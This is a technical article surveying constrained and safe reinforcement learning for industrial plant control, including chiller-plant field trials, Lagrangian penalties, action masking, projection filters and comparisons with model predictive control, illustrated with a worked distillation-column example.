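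Ordinary accuracy scores didn't reveal the fault, so the team wrote tests for the model. Each test takes a moment from the records, changes one setting, and compares the predicted effect with the one engineers expect. For example, running two chillers instead of one should increase energy use when the building needs about 200 tons of cooling (a ton is about 3.5 kW) and reduce it at 800 tons. The engineers came up with a few dozen such relationships and confirmed them in the data. The team then used the average gap between predicted and expected effects, scaled so that different quantities could be combined, as the main criterion for deploying a new model.

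One such test would have exposed the wrong profit formulas that fitted the column's records, because none of them predicts that extra steam lowers profit.

To make the networks' predictions more responsive to the settings, the team cut the inputs from 176 available measurements to 50 and gave different groups of predictions their own inputs. They accepted that this sometimes reduced ordinary accuracy. Even then, the model did not learn how the number of pumps between the chillers and the towers affected energy use. The team fixed this by training only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although they had about ten times as much from the old controller. Luo and colleagues suspect that the settings varied together too closely in the old data for the model to separate their effects.

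At five-minute intervals, a plant adds only about 300 records a day, and the facility managers expected the agent to match the old controller within a few weeks. BCOOLER therefore had to try unfamiliar settings on a working plant while its model was still poor. The action constraints and the ability to return control to the old controller mattered most during this period.

### Chillers that must not switch too often

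One constraint barred a chiller from switching on or off more than once every two hours. Before turning a chiller off, an agent that decides every five minutes would have to predict whether the others could carry the load for the next two hours, but BCOOLER's networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The team instead used engineering knowledge and past data to write rules for the number of chillers, and the learned model then chose the other settings. The order in which chillers start can change only every few weeks, and the team left it out of the tests.

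Several of the same researchers also tried to train an agent to make the decision. In *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Wong, Dutta and colleagues (2022) simulated a plant with two chillers and rewarded agents for low energy use, acceptable temperatures and equal use of both machines. A single agent switched the chillers every five minutes, because this immediately evened out their use and raised the reward. When the researchers penalized frequent switching, the agents learned nothing useful. They then split the task between two agents. One chose which chillers ran and for how long, from five minutes to four hours, and the other adjusted temperatures between those choices.

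The pair ran each chiller for a few hours at a time and used 10% less energy than the single agent. Their total reward was slightly lower, however, so anyone comparing the agents by reward would have picked the single agent, which wears out the chillers. The pair also had no firm minimum running time. They avoided short runs because each start uses energy, and unlike a written two-hour rule, that behavior could change with the price of energy.

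Some chiller plants have a free-cooling mode for cold weather, which cools the water without running the compressors and changes which settings and constraints apply. Luo and colleagues list action masking among their remedies. In practice, BCOOLER always produced values for all twelve settings, and the plant ignored those that didn't apply in the current mode. This approach is simple and lets one agent handle both modes and decide when to switch.

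It also fills the log with requests that no machine carried out, which can mislead an agent that learns from them. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports a similar mismatch from a month-long deployment in a home, where the agent acted on the equipment through a thermostat. It recommends removing records from training when the chosen and implemented actions differ.

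### What the two tests measured

BCOOLER and the old controller ran each plant on alternate days, so that both ran in similar weather and on similar days of the week. Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after each change of controller and compared energy use only between hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, assigns the 9% to the university and the 13% to the commercial building, following the order in which Luo and colleagues introduce the sites.

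This is stronger evidence than a comparison with the previous year's bills. The test was also fair to the old controller, because engineers had tuned it before the tests began. The savings were smallest in hot weather and at high load, when the machines run close to capacity and the agent has few options. Savings should therefore be smaller at a plant that runs at full load for most of the year.

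The savings count only the chiller plant's energy use. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, explain why it matters what a measurement includes. In their simulated example, better control of one room cut its heating cost by $1.83 over five days, or 18%. The neighbouring rooms lost heat to it and cost $1.21 more to heat, so the whole building saved only $0.62, about 1.5%. Luo and colleagues avoided this error because their plants cooled whole buildings. But warmer chilled water can make a building's fans use more power, which isn't counted in the plant's energy use.

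Luo and colleagues report average rates of meeting the constraints for one of the two tests. In that test, BCOOLER met the outcome constraints most of the time, at about the same rate as the old controller. This is somewhat reassuring, but an average doesn't show how long or how badly the agent broke a limit. Some recorded violations came from limits that were too tight, so the rate partly depends on how well the limits were set.

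The study can't show which remedy mattered most. To test one, the team would have had to run the plant with and without it through different weather, while the equipment aged, sensors drifted and engineers changed the software. Three months was too short for this. Savings grew during the test, and Luo and colleagues say more data, software fixes and autumn weather may explain the increase. The sensitivity tests have the best direct support, since they exposed a fault that accuracy scores had missed.

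### What has followed

Rawat still counts the study as two field trials rather than a lasting rollout. Trane has since moved towards other methods. It launched a commercial control service that runs on software from BrainBox AI, a company it later bought. In August 2026, Trane Technologies (2026) announced an MPC system with a learned model of each building's temperatures. Users can set comfort ranges and limit how often equipment switches on and off, so the two-hour rule would be an ordinary constraint in this system. The company reports savings of up to 19% in early tests and describes the work as exploratory, with field trials still to come.

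Phaidra continued with reinforcement learning and had agents running all four of Merck's chiller plants by April 2022. The results were weaker than in the one-plant trial, which Phaidra attributes to the water loop the plants share. Each agent had stayed within its own plant's limits, but what one plant could usefully do depended on the other three. In 2023, Phaidra added a fifth agent to divide the load among the plants.

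Other groups have used learning controllers in real buildings. *From Data to Valves* (2026) documents one that sets cooling valves every five minutes, with a separate model to estimate what would have happened without the controller. The paper nevertheless describes real deployments as few.

### Finding the limits that conflict

When no setting satisfies every constraint, engineers can search for a group of constraints that can't all hold at once, but where removing any one makes the rest possible. Such a group is usually called an irreducible infeasible subset, a name that *Diagnosing Infeasible Optimization Problems Using Large Language Models* (2023) traces to a 1991 paper by Chinneck and Dravnieks.

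A simple way to find the group is to leave out one constraint at a time. If the remaining constraints still conflict, the one left out isn't needed to explain the problem and stays out. If they no longer conflict, it goes back in. With the order for at least 95 t/h of feed, the column has seven constraints:

| Constraint left out | Do the remaining ones still conflict? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feed at most 100 | Yes | Stays out |
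| Steam at least 8 | Yes | Stays out |
| Steam at most 20 | Yes | Stays out |
| Purity | Yes | Stays out |
| Flooding | No, feed 95 with steam 17 works | Goes back |
| Manager's steam rule | No, feed 95 with steam 15 works | Goes back |
| Order for at least 95 | No, feed 80 with steam 14 works | Goes back |

Seven checks reduce the problem to three constraints that people can discuss. BCOOLER's 83 constraints would need 83 checks. A plant can have several conflicts at once, so the search has to start again after each one is resolved. For example, if boiler repairs also limited steam to 14 t/h, a feed of 95 would be short of the 14.25 t/h it needs for purity, even if the manager's rule were withdrawn.

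A solver can determine exactly whether any settings satisfy a set of linear limits, but BCOOLER's method tests only a sample of combinations and can miss those that pass. If each of twelve settings had to fall within a particular tenth of its range, only one random combination in a trillion would pass, and a sample of 100,000 would almost certainly contain none. BCOOLER improves the odds by searching near the current settings, but finding no candidates still doesn't prove that the constraints conflict. Before anyone relaxes a limit, it is worth searching more finely or checking whether the last settings that worked still pass.

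Commercial solvers such as CPLEX and Gurobi can find a group of conflicting constraints and suggest a repair. *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes how they allow each constraint to be relaxed, penalize the amount of relaxation, and minimize the total penalty. The paper adds that most existing methods aim for the smallest change and often overlook what users want.

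The smallest change to the column's constraints depends on their units. If the order stays at a feed of 95, either the steam figure in the manager's rule must drop by 0.75 t/h or the flooding limit must rise by 3. If every unit of change is weighted equally, the solver relaxes the manager's rule. With that rule in kilograms per hour, the same change would count as 750, and the solver would raise the flooding limit instead, although the trays would still flood. Engineers therefore need to mark which constraints must never be relaxed, such as physical limits and permits, before they ask for a repair.

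Language models can explain a conflict to people who don't read equations. *OptiChat* (2025) presents a chatbot that isolates the conflicting constraints with a standard tool and describes them in plain words. It took less than a minute on an infeasible model, while experts with the same kind of tool took 23 to 55 minutes. The experts' time included writing a description of the whole model, so the diagnosis alone would have taken less. The manager would still have to say why the steam rule requires 17 t/h and whether 16 would be enough.

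## Building constraints into training

BCOOLER's neural networks never had to learn the limits, because a filter removed forbidden settings at every decision. Engineers can also use a written list of limits during training, so that the agent itself proposes feasible settings. They can let the training program adjust the penalties for violating the limits, or they can restrict the agent's choices.

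### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

A fixed penalty works only if its weight exceeds the shadow price of the limit, and engineers seldom know that price. The Lagrangian method finds a sufficient weight during training. It starts from a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a standard way of stating a decision problem that keeps the limits separate from the reward. With one limit, the task is to

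maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ κ

J(π) is the total reward expected under the policy π, C(π) is the total amount by which that policy is expected to break the limit, and κ is the amount allowed. Both totals discount later decisions by γ. The method then repeats three steps:

1. Train the agent for a while on J(π) − λ(C(π) − κ), which is the reward minus a penalty with weight λ.
2. Run the agent and measure C(π).
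3. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η(C(π) − κ)), where η is a step size.

In the column example, C can be the average steam shortfall per decision, with κ set to zero. With λ at 15, the agent proposes a feed of 100 with steam of 8, which is 7 t/h short. A step size of 1 raises λ to 15 + 7 = 22, above the threshold of 20, so after more training the agent proposes steam of 15. The shortfall is then zero and λ stays at 22. If the price of steam later rises to 30 and training continues, λ passes 30 in two rounds, but a finished policy with a frozen weight would not adapt.

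With a step size of 0.01, λ rises by only 0.07 a round, so the agent makes impure product for 72 rounds before λ passes 20. That is harmless in a simulator, but it rules out training this way on the plant.

### Limits that hold only on average

Suppose the engineer allows an average shortfall of 0.7 t/h. The first update now raises λ from 15 to 21.3, and the agent obeys the limit. While there is no shortfall, λ falls by 0.7 a round, reaching 19.9 after two rounds. The agent then goes back to steam of 8, and λ jumps to 26.2. The cycle repeats every ten rounds, with one round 7 t/h short and nine with no shortfall, so the average shortfall is exactly the 0.7 t/h the engineer allowed.

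Holding steam steady at 14.3 also gives an average shortfall of 0.7, and both patterns earn 714 per decision. They are therefore equally good under the CMDP, although a customer might accept slightly impure product every day but reject a tank made with half the steam.

Discounting loosens the allowance further. With γ at 0.95, a constant shortfall of 0.7 t/h has a discounted total of 14. An agent could keep the product pure for 45 decisions, about eleven hours, then run 7 t/h short forever, and its discounted total would still be just under 14.

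An allowance of zero permits no shortfall at all, because shortfalls can't be negative and so can't cancel out in the average. Agents can't meet that requirement if the steam flow occasionally dips further than any reasonable margin would cover. Some shortfall then always remains, so λ rises after every measurement, and training ends with the oversized penalties that make agents overcautious.

Bloor and colleagues point out that process plants typically need limits to hold at every step, during training as well as in operation. Standard constrained methods mostly ensure that limits hold on average, and only for the finished policy.

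Some methods in the survey aim to keep a whole run within every limit with the required probability. They tighten each limit by a margin and tune the margins along with the policy. A requirement on the whole run is stricter than the same requirement on each decision. For example, at a feed of 90, with the flow varying by 0.3 t/h, a steam set point of 13.77 keeps the risk of impure product to 5% at each decision, but if the variations are independent, the chance of a full day without a breach is below 1%. A set point of 13.8 would remove the risk here because the variation is bounded. In most plants the variation has no fixed bound, so the margin depends on how well the simulator reproduces rare dips.

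### Where constrained algorithms fail

In *SafeOR-Gym*, Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) tested five constrained learning algorithms on industrial planning and scheduling problems. The problems have no random element, so an optimisation solver could find the best possible reward with every limit enforced. The table compares that optimum with the result of a Lagrangian algorithm, one of the two best performers overall. The violation score is zero when the agent breaks no limit, and its units differ between problems.

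| Problem | Solver's reward | Lagrangian agent's reward | Agent's violation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding a power grid | −268 | −352 | 0 |
| Managing stock in a supply chain | 11,266 | 7,198 | 0 |
| Running and maintaining compressors | −1,222 | −1,273 | 20 |
| Switching generators on and off | −197,258 | −218,334 | 9 |
| Running a grid with batteries | −54,173 | −90,266 | 0.02 |
| Blending streams to a specification | 1,800 | 0.03 | 190 |
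| Scheduling batches, version 1 | 364 | −12 | 71 |
| Scheduling batches, version 2 | 364 | −11 | 71 |

Ramanujam and colleagues count a result as reasonable if the reward is within 35% of the optimum and violations are few. At least one algorithm met this standard on each of the first four problems, but none did on the last four. Among those four, the blending and batch-scheduling results are the most discouraging for process plants. The blending agent earned almost no reward and still broke limits.

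Ramanujam and colleagues conclude that current algorithms do poorly when a problem mixes on-off decisions with continuous ones or has strongly curved limits. On-off decisions can't be the whole explanation, because the generator and compressor problems include them too. In batch scheduling, every task also ties up equipment and materials for several periods, so a choice that looks harmless now can leave no feasible choice later. They suspect that the combination of on-off decisions and these lasting commitments causes the difficulty. For the battery problem, they suggest that poorly tuned penalty settings may be the cause.

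The compressor problem also shows why a reward score alone is a poor guide. Another algorithm reached −1,188, better than the solver's optimum, but only by breaking limits that the solver's solution met. Its violation score was 752.

Among the remedies that they propose is to enforce hard limits at the moment when the agent selects an action.

### Removing settings before the agent chooses

Action masking builds constraints into training for agents that choose from a list of actions. Before each choice, a program removes the infeasible actions, and the agent picks the best of those left. The agent therefore never spends training time on settings that the plant cannot run. *Learning to Generate All Feasible Actions* (Theile, Bernardini and colleagues, 2024) cites significant improvements from masking in driving, drone path planning and vehicle routing.

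Suppose the column agent chooses feed in steps of 10 t/h and steam in steps of 2 t/h. That gives 35 pairs, of which 18 satisfy the purity and flooding limits. The best is a feed of 90 t/h with 14 t/h of steam, which earns 620. No pair with a feed of 100 t/h meets the limits, because the only steam flow that works at that feed is 15 t/h, which is not one of the options. Using steps of 1 t/h for both would include it but increase the number of pairs to 533, and with a dozen settings instead of two, there would be too many combinations to test.

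A mask guarantees only that the agent won't choose the actions it removes. For action constraints, such as a valve's range, this effectively guarantees feasibility. For purity and flooding constraints, feasibility depends on the program's formulas, which can become inaccurate as the trays foul.

Limits on the rate of change can make the mask too strict. The column's steam flow can change by at most 1.5 t/h between decisions, but the flows on the list are 2 t/h apart. A mask that enforces the rate limit therefore removes every flow except the current one, and the agent can never change the steam flow unless the list has smaller steps.

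The mask must also stay in place after training. The agent was never penalized for choosing a masked setting, so its value estimates for those settings are arbitrary, and without the mask it might well choose one.

An agent that chooses from a continuous range can't test each possible setting in turn. Bloor and colleagues describe an alternative in which, at every decision, a solver searches for the setting with the highest estimated value within the known limits. This can work even when the agent's estimates are wrong. The formula 5.77F + 1.15S fitted the column's records but led the agent to flood the column. Once the solver includes the purity and flooding limits, the same formula gives a feed of 100 with steam of 15, which is the true optimum even though its steam term is wrong.

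### Learning from the nearest feasible setting

A training program can replace each infeasible choice with the nearest feasible setting instead of removing it. This complicates record-keeping, because the reward results from the setting the plant ran rather than the one the agent chose.

Park, Min and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with distance-based incentive/penalty (DIP) updates*, solve it with two updates. Their agent chooses from a grid of settings. If its choice ã is infeasible, a solver finds the setting x that minimises

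‖x − ã‖² subject to Gx ≤ h

where Gx ≤ h stands for all the limits, written as straight lines. The plant runs x, and the program then changes the agent's value estimates in two ways:

- The grid settings around x gain value from the result, and the closest gain most.
- The original choice ã gets the same result minus a penalty proportional to yᵀ(Gã − h). This multiplies the amount by which ã breaks each limit by y, the shadow price of that limit in the search for x.

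If the column agent chooses a feed of 100 with steam of 20, F + 4S is 180, which is 20 over the limit of 160. The nearest feasible setting is a feed of 98.8 with steam of 15.3. The shadow price is 2.35, so the penalty term is 2.35 × 20 = 47.

The shadow price makes the penalty independent of the limit's units. Earlier methods added up the raw violations, so if an engineer rewrote the flooding limit in kilograms, the violation would become 20,000 and outweigh any violation in tonnes. In Park and colleagues' method, the shadow price falls by the same factor of 1,000, so the penalty term stays at 47.

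They tested the method on 2018 data from a university microgrid in South Korea, a small power system with solar panels and a battery. They added simulated generators and customers who could cut demand. The agent chose among 693 combinations every hour. After training on 28 days of data, it ran the 29th at an average cost of 10,766 won an hour, compared with 10,330 for an optimal schedule and 13,963 for the same agent with the older penalty. The 4% gap to the optimum may not be typical, because they tested only one day.

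Because the solver checks every choice, the plant never receives a setting that breaks a limit written into it. But those limits must be linear and known in advance, so for purity or temperature this guarantee is no better than the mask's. The replacement setting also lies on the edge of the feasible set, where a small meter error is enough to flood the column.

With the coarse steps from the masking example, the grid setting closest to the replacement is a feed of 100 with steam of 16, which also floods the column. The update that rewards neighbours raises this setting's value, and the penalty lowers it again when the agent picks it.

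### Generating only feasible settings

Theile and colleagues object that an agent corrected in this way doesn't use the limits to learn, so it has to propose many infeasible settings before it stops doing so. Their alternative, action mapping, splits the task between two networks. One learns to turn any input number into a feasible setting, and the other learns which input number gives the highest reward.

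For the column, an engineer can write the first part by hand. Let z₁ and z₂ be any numbers between 0 and 1. The feed is 60 + 40z₁, and the steam is a fraction z₂ of the way from the minimum that meets the purity requirement to the maximum that the column can take. With z₁ = 0.75 and z₂ = 0.5, the feed is 90 and the steam is 15.5. Every choice of z₁ and z₂ gives a feasible setting, so an agent that chooses them can't propose an infeasible one. The agent can still propose any feasible setting, because each one corresponds to some choice of z₁ and z₂.

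Without such formulas, a network must learn the conversion from a test that only shows whether a setting is feasible. The training program draws many random inputs, adds noise to the network's resulting settings, and tests them all. To spread the settings evenly over the whole feasible set, it then shifts the network's output away from infeasible or crowded regions and towards feasible regions that the output covers too thinly.

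In one of Theile and colleagues' tests, the network proposed short curved paths for a robot among obstacles. On two maps, 254 of 256 proposals were feasible. On a third map, where the feasible paths formed four small and widely separated groups, more proposals were infeasible. Theile and colleagues think these probably lie between the groups, because a network's output changes smoothly as its input changes. Another version of the training rule avoided this by covering only one group. In a cooling plant, an agent trained that way could end up never proposing free cooling.

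The 2024 study trained only the network that produces feasible actions and left the choice among them to later work. It also concerned robots and included no tests on a process plant. Even with under 1% of proposals infeasible, an agent that decides every 15 minutes would make about five infeasible proposals a week.

### States from which the plant can recover

A setting can satisfy every limit now and still make a later breach unavoidable. Suppose another unit sets the column's feed and gives 15 minutes' notice before raising it from 70 to 90 t/h. At a feed of 70, steam of 11 is enough for purity. In 15 minutes the steam can rise only to 12.5, but the new feed needs 13.5. An agent that keeps the steam at 12 or more can always respond in time.

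A control invariant set is a group of plant states, each with at least one permitted action that keeps the plant in the group. *Control invariant set enhanced reinforcement learning for process control* (Bo, Yin and Liu, 2023) used such a set to train an agent for a simulated reactor. The agent could choose a coolant temperature between 285 and 315 K, and had to keep the reactor between 345 and 355 K. Some combinations of temperature and concentration were within the limits but outside the set, and from those states no permitted coolant temperature could prevent a later breach.

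Bo and colleagues changed the training in three ways. Every episode started inside the set. The agent received a reward of 10,000 for each step that ended inside the set and a penalty of 1,000 for each step that ended outside. After a step outside, the simulator returned the reactor to its previous state, so that the agent could try again instead of collecting data from a state it could not recover from.

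| Training episodes | Failed tests, trained with the set | Failed tests, trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8.42% | 34.30% |
| 30,000 | 6.55% | 19.83% |
| 50,000 | 4.84% | 14.58% |

The three changes together clearly speed up learning, since 10,000 episodes with them gave fewer failures than 50,000 without them. Bo and colleagues made all three at once, so the test doesn't show which one helped most. The result of training also depends heavily on luck. When they repeated the 10,000-episode training 20 times with the same design, the best agent failed in 2 of 10,000 tests and the worst failed in 1,390.

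Even the best of these agents isn't guaranteed to stay inside the set, so Bo and colleagues add a supervisor during operation. It predicts the next state, retrains the agent if the prediction lies outside the set, and falls back on a table of safe actions if retraining takes too long. With the supervisor, the reactor stayed inside the set in all 10,000 runs. This result depends on having an exact model of the reactor and being able to calculate the set, which is feasible for two states but much harder for a column with hundreds. The reward didn't include profit, so the study doesn't show how much money the agent would have given up to stay inside the set.

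### Tuning a recipe

Batch plants usually follow an operating recipe, a sequence of steps such as raising the feed at a set rate until the vessel holds a set amount, then holding the temperature. Experts choose the steps and tune the numbers by experience. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, Brandner and Lucia (2025) keep the steps and let a reinforcement-learning agent choose the numbers.

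The test used a simulated reactor that makes a polymer. The recipe has three phases and 14 numbers, including feed rates, temperature set points, the gains of the temperature controller and the conditions that end a phase. The agent sets the numbers for one phase, the simulator runs that phase to its end, and the agent then sets those for the next phase based on the state the reactor has reached. It makes 14 choices per batch, whereas an ordinary agent would make one at every time step.

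Brandner and Lucia also trained 288 ordinary agents that controlled the feed and coolant temperatures directly. Only 58 finished every one of the 50 test batches within five hours, and only two of those broke limits in fewer than 5% of the recorded states. The best broke limits in 1.54% of states and took longer per batch than a hand-tuned recipe. The recipe agents broke no limits in the same 50 batches and were on average more than an hour faster than the hand-tuned recipe.

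This is the clearest evidence for restricting an agent's choices on a process plant, although it comes from a simulator. Fifty batches without a violation are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a violation rate of nearly 6%. The reward also penalised violations heavily, so the recipe wasn't solely responsible for the result. Brandner and Lucia modelled the recipe on the path that nonlinear MPC had followed in the same reactor, so much of the expertise in it came from an optimiser.

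A recipe for the column could fix the steam at 0.16 t per tonne of feed and let the agent choose only the feed, between 60 and 97 t/h. Any steady feed in that range satisfies both limits, but the recipe must also raise the feed slowly enough for the steam to keep up. At a feed of 97 t/h, the column earns about 660 per decision instead of 700, and training can't recover the difference because the recipe excludes the best setting. When fouling lowers the flooding limit to 150, any feed above 91 t/h floods the column. An expert then has to change the range, but can see which number to change.

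### The comparison with model predictive control

MPC already works with explicit limits, so a process engineer could fairly question the effort of building them into an agent's training. For the column, a solver finds the best setting almost instantly. If fouling lowers the flooding limit to 150, the engineer changes one number, and the solver returns a feed of 93.75 with steam of 14.06. A trained agent would need retraining unless its designers had made the limit one of its inputs. Bloor and colleagues call explicit constraint handling a major advantage of MPC and a major challenge for reinforcement learning.

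One argument for a trained policy over MPC is that it needs only a quick calculation, while MPC needs a full optimisation. The difference hardly matters on a column where the controller acts every 15 minutes. It matters for models with many phases, start-ups or flows that vary through the equipment. Brandner and Lucia explain that engineers can simulate such models but often can't optimise them in real time. On-off decisions also slow a solver down, but the SafeOR-Gym results weaken this part of the argument, because the solver found the optimum in the same batch-scheduling problems where every learning algorithm failed.

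Advocates of learning also point to the cost of building a model for MPC. This argument is sound if the agent learns from plant records, which have gaps. It is much weaker if the agent trains on a simulator, because someone has to build the simulator too.

A study of gas compression on an offshore platform illustrates both replies. In *Reinforcement Learning Supervisory Control with Fuzzy-Logic Reward for Multistage Gas Compression*, Torraca Neto, Giraldo and colleagues (2026) write that MPC remains hard to use offshore partly because of the modelling effort and computing it requires. They then train their agent on a dynamic model of the platform. The agent makes small, bounded changes to five set points (four pressures and a bypass flow). The existing control loops still control the equipment, and the existing protection against surge, a damaging reversal of flow in a compressor, remains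 in place. Temperature limits enter the reward as penalties.

In the simulated test, the gas flow into the system suddenly rose by 20 kg a second. The agent's total tracking error was about 54% lower than with fixed set points and close to that of a nonlinear MPC benchmark, and the agent needed much less computation during operation. It also reacted more aggressively than the benchmark and let the compressors get hotter, breaching the temperature limit more often at one stage. Torraca Neto and colleagues conclude that the agent needs additional safety mechanisms.

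Neither comparison was demanding. Fixed set points don't respond to a change in load. The MPC benchmark compared only 16 random sequences of changes at a time. It also used the agent's own objective, so it appears to have treated temperature limits as penalties and lacked MPC's main advantage, which is enforcing them as constraints. The agent was therefore close only to a small random search, and even that search kept the compressors cooler. The training episodes lasted 300 seconds and the disturbance came at 400 seconds, so the agent may never have been trained on it, which could explain some of the overheating.

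The case for reinforcement learning is stronger when the process model is wrong. Bloor and colleagues cite a bioprocess study in which an agent trained on an approximate model, then adapted to the true process, outperformed nonlinear MPC. In most published comparisons, including Brandner and Lucia's, MPC has the exact model, so no agent can be expected to beat it.

Combining reinforcement learning with MPC avoids having to choose between them. In one design from the survey, an agent updates the parameters of the MPC model as a catalyst loses activity. In another, the agent supplies an estimate of what will happen beyond MPC's prediction horizon, which helps when a process responds slowly. In both designs, MPC chooses the final settings within explicit limits.

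Even with MPC, there may be no feasible setting. Suppose the flooding limit on F + 4S is 150 and a customer's order requires a feed of at least 95. Purity then requires 14.25 t/h of steam, which brings F + 4S to 152, so no setting meets all three requirements. Industrial MPC packages commonly let engineers rank the limits, and the controller relaxes the lowest-ranked one first. If the order ranks lowest, the feed drops to 93.75 and the product stays pure. If purity ranks lowest, the feed stays at 95 and the column gets 0.5 t/h less steam than purity requires.

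The Lagrangian method has no such ranking. If purity and the order each have their own weight and both limits can't be met at once, the weights keep rising without settling. The agent switches between making impure product and missing the order, and the plant gets whichever behavior the agent had when training stopped.

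## Checking and correcting each proposal before it is sent

Training can make infeasible proposals rare, but some will remain, and a trained policy doesn't adapt when the plant changes. Engineers can therefore put a safety filter between the agent and the control system. This separate program tests each proposal and passes it on, changes it or blocks it.

### Limits on one setting at a time

The simplest filter clips each setting to its permitted range, so a proposal for 22 t/h of steam is reduced to the maximum of 20 t/h. The filter can also limit how fast a setting changes. Neither step needs a model of the column.

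Neither test catches a conflict between settings, so a feed of 100 t/h with steam of 20 still passes and floods the column. The rate limit can at most delay the flooding.

Clipping can make a good proposal infeasible. The agent chooses feed and steam rates that work together. If it proposes a large increase in both and the filter slows only the steam increase, the product is impure until the steam reaches the proposed rate.

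### The nearest feasible setting

Projection applies all the limits together and sends the nearest feasible setting, as Park and colleagues' solver did during training. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, write it as an optimisation problem:

minimise ½‖ũ − u‖² subject to s(x, ũ) ≤ 0

Here u is the agent's proposal, ũ is the setting that the filter sends, and s(x, ũ) ≤ 0 means that ũ meets all the limits in the plant's current state x. If u already meets these limits, the filter sends it unchanged.

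A feed of 100 with steam of 20 exceeds the flooding limit on F + 4S by 20. The shortest way back runs at right angles to the flooding line, so the filter takes four tonnes off the steam for every tonne it takes off the feed. Each tonne taken off the feed therefore lowers F + 4S by 1 + 16 = 17, and the filter must cut the feed by 20/17, or about 1.2, and the steam by about 4.7. It sends a feed of 98.8 with steam of 15.3. The purity limit requires steam of at least 14.8 at that feed, so this setting meets both limits.

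Correcting a proposal to meet one limit can make it violate another. If an engineer sets the filter's flooding limit at 156 to leave a margin, the same calculation gives a feed of 98.6 with steam of 14.4, which is too little steam to meet the purity limit. A solver that handles both limits at once sends a feed of 97.5 with steam of 14.6, where the two limits meet.

The answer also depends on how the filter measures distance.

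| Distance measured in | Feed sent (t/h) | Steam sent (t/h) | Profit per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| t/h for both settings | 98.8 | 15.3 | 682 |
| Share of each setting's range | 91.8 | 17.0 | 577 |
| t/h for feed, kg/h for steam | 80 | 20 | 400 |

All three settings are feasible, but none earns the 700 available at feed 100 and steam 15. The filter minimises the size of the correction without accounting for its cost. Bo and colleagues similarly object that stand-alone filters account for safety but not the controller's other goals. An engineer can reduce the loss by weighting each setting according to the cost of changing it.

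Markgraf and colleagues assume that the feasible set is convex, so each proposal has only one nearest feasible point. A cooling plant with two operating modes may have two separate feasible regions. A slight change in the proposal could then switch the correction from one mode to the other.

Even a feasible correction can leave the product short of steam during the transition, because the feed rises immediately while the steam takes time to arrive. Starting from a feed of 80 and 14 t/h of steam, a filter that also checked the transition would limit the feed to 93.3 at first, the most that 14 t/h can support, and raise it as more steam arrives.

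### Correcting an agent in a simulated data centre

The column's limits are simple formulas, but checking most limits on outcomes requires a prediction. In *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) tested projection on simulated data centres. Every 15 minutes, an agent set the temperature and flow of the air supplied to the servers. The air in the hall had to stay at or below 32 °C. If the filter predicted a higher temperature, it searched for the smallest change to the agent's settings that would keep the air within the limit.

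In its simplest form, the prediction is a heat balance:

hall temperature = supply temperature + c × server power / air flow

The team fitted the constant c to records from a conventional controller that had kept the hall at safe temperatures. The heat balance also holds at temperatures outside those records. A neural network trained on the same records predicted unsafe temperatures badly. Its average error fell below 0.5 °C only after training on random actions, including unsafe ones. A version of the heat balance that tracked temperature over time had an error below 0.9 °C using only the safe records.

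Wang and colleagues then simulated the centre with a server load recorded at a real one.

| Controller | Average power (kW) | Violations | Median size of violation (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 110.7 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Agent with penalties only | 79.5 | 3,446 | 4.46 |
| Agent with filter | 81.3 | 42 | 0.65 |
| Agent with filter that expects the steepest rise in load | 82.2 | 18 | 0.34 |

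The most cautious filter removed more than 99% of the violations while using about 3% more power than the agent with penalties only. It couldn't remove the rest because the load and temperature are partly random. The simulation repeated only two days of recorded load, so the evidence is limited.

The quality of the prediction mattered more than the projection itself. In an easier test with a fixed daily load, the filter allowed five violations in 50 days of training. Another filter, which solved the same kind of problem with a linear approximation of the temperature, allowed about 500, roughly as many as penalties alone. But its violations were smaller. Three quarters of them were below 2.3 °C, while the same share were below 14.5 °C with penalties alone.

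### Looking further ahead

A setting that is safe at the next decision can still leave the plant with no safe choice afterwards. A predictive safety filter passes a proposal only if it can find later settings that keep the plant within its limits and bring it to a safe state. A safe state is one from which a known controller can keep the plant within its limits indefinitely, as in the invariant sets used in training.

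Suppose another unit sets the column's feed and will raise it from 80 to 95 in 30 minutes. Steam is at 18, and the agent proposes 19. At a feed of 80, F + 4S would be 156, so a check of the next decision alone would pass the proposal. But steam could then fall only to 17.5 by the time the feed rises, and F + 4S would reach 165. Steam can be at most 16.25 at the new feed, so it must be no higher than 17.75 one decision earlier. The filter sends 17.75 and keeps 16.25 as the next step of its plan. If it can't find a new plan at the next decision, it can still carry out the old one, provided the plant has behaved as predicted.

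A control barrier function instead limits how fast the plant may approach a limit. It is a quantity h that is positive inside the limit and zero on it. For flooding, h can be 160 − F − 4S. The filter then requires that

h(next) ≥ (1 − a) × h(now)

where a is a number between 0 and 1. At feed 80 and steam 14, h is 24. With a = 0.25, it must still be at least 18 after one decision, 13.5 after two and 10.1 after three. The column can move quickly when it is far from flooding but must slow down as it gets closer. According to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025), one common design solves a small optimisation problem at each step and changes the agent's action only when it would violate the constraint. The rule costs some profit, because the best setting has an h of zero and the column can only creep towards it.

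Both methods need a model of how the plant changes over time. The predictive filter needs the model to cover the whole look-ahead period, and it also needs a safe state to aim for. The barrier function needs to know how the settings affect h, which is harder to determine for a reactor temperature than for the column's flooding formula. Bo and colleagues note that barrier functions are difficult to apply to process plants because the plants are large, tightly interconnected and highly nonlinear. Most research combining invariant sets with reinforcement learning has been in robotics.

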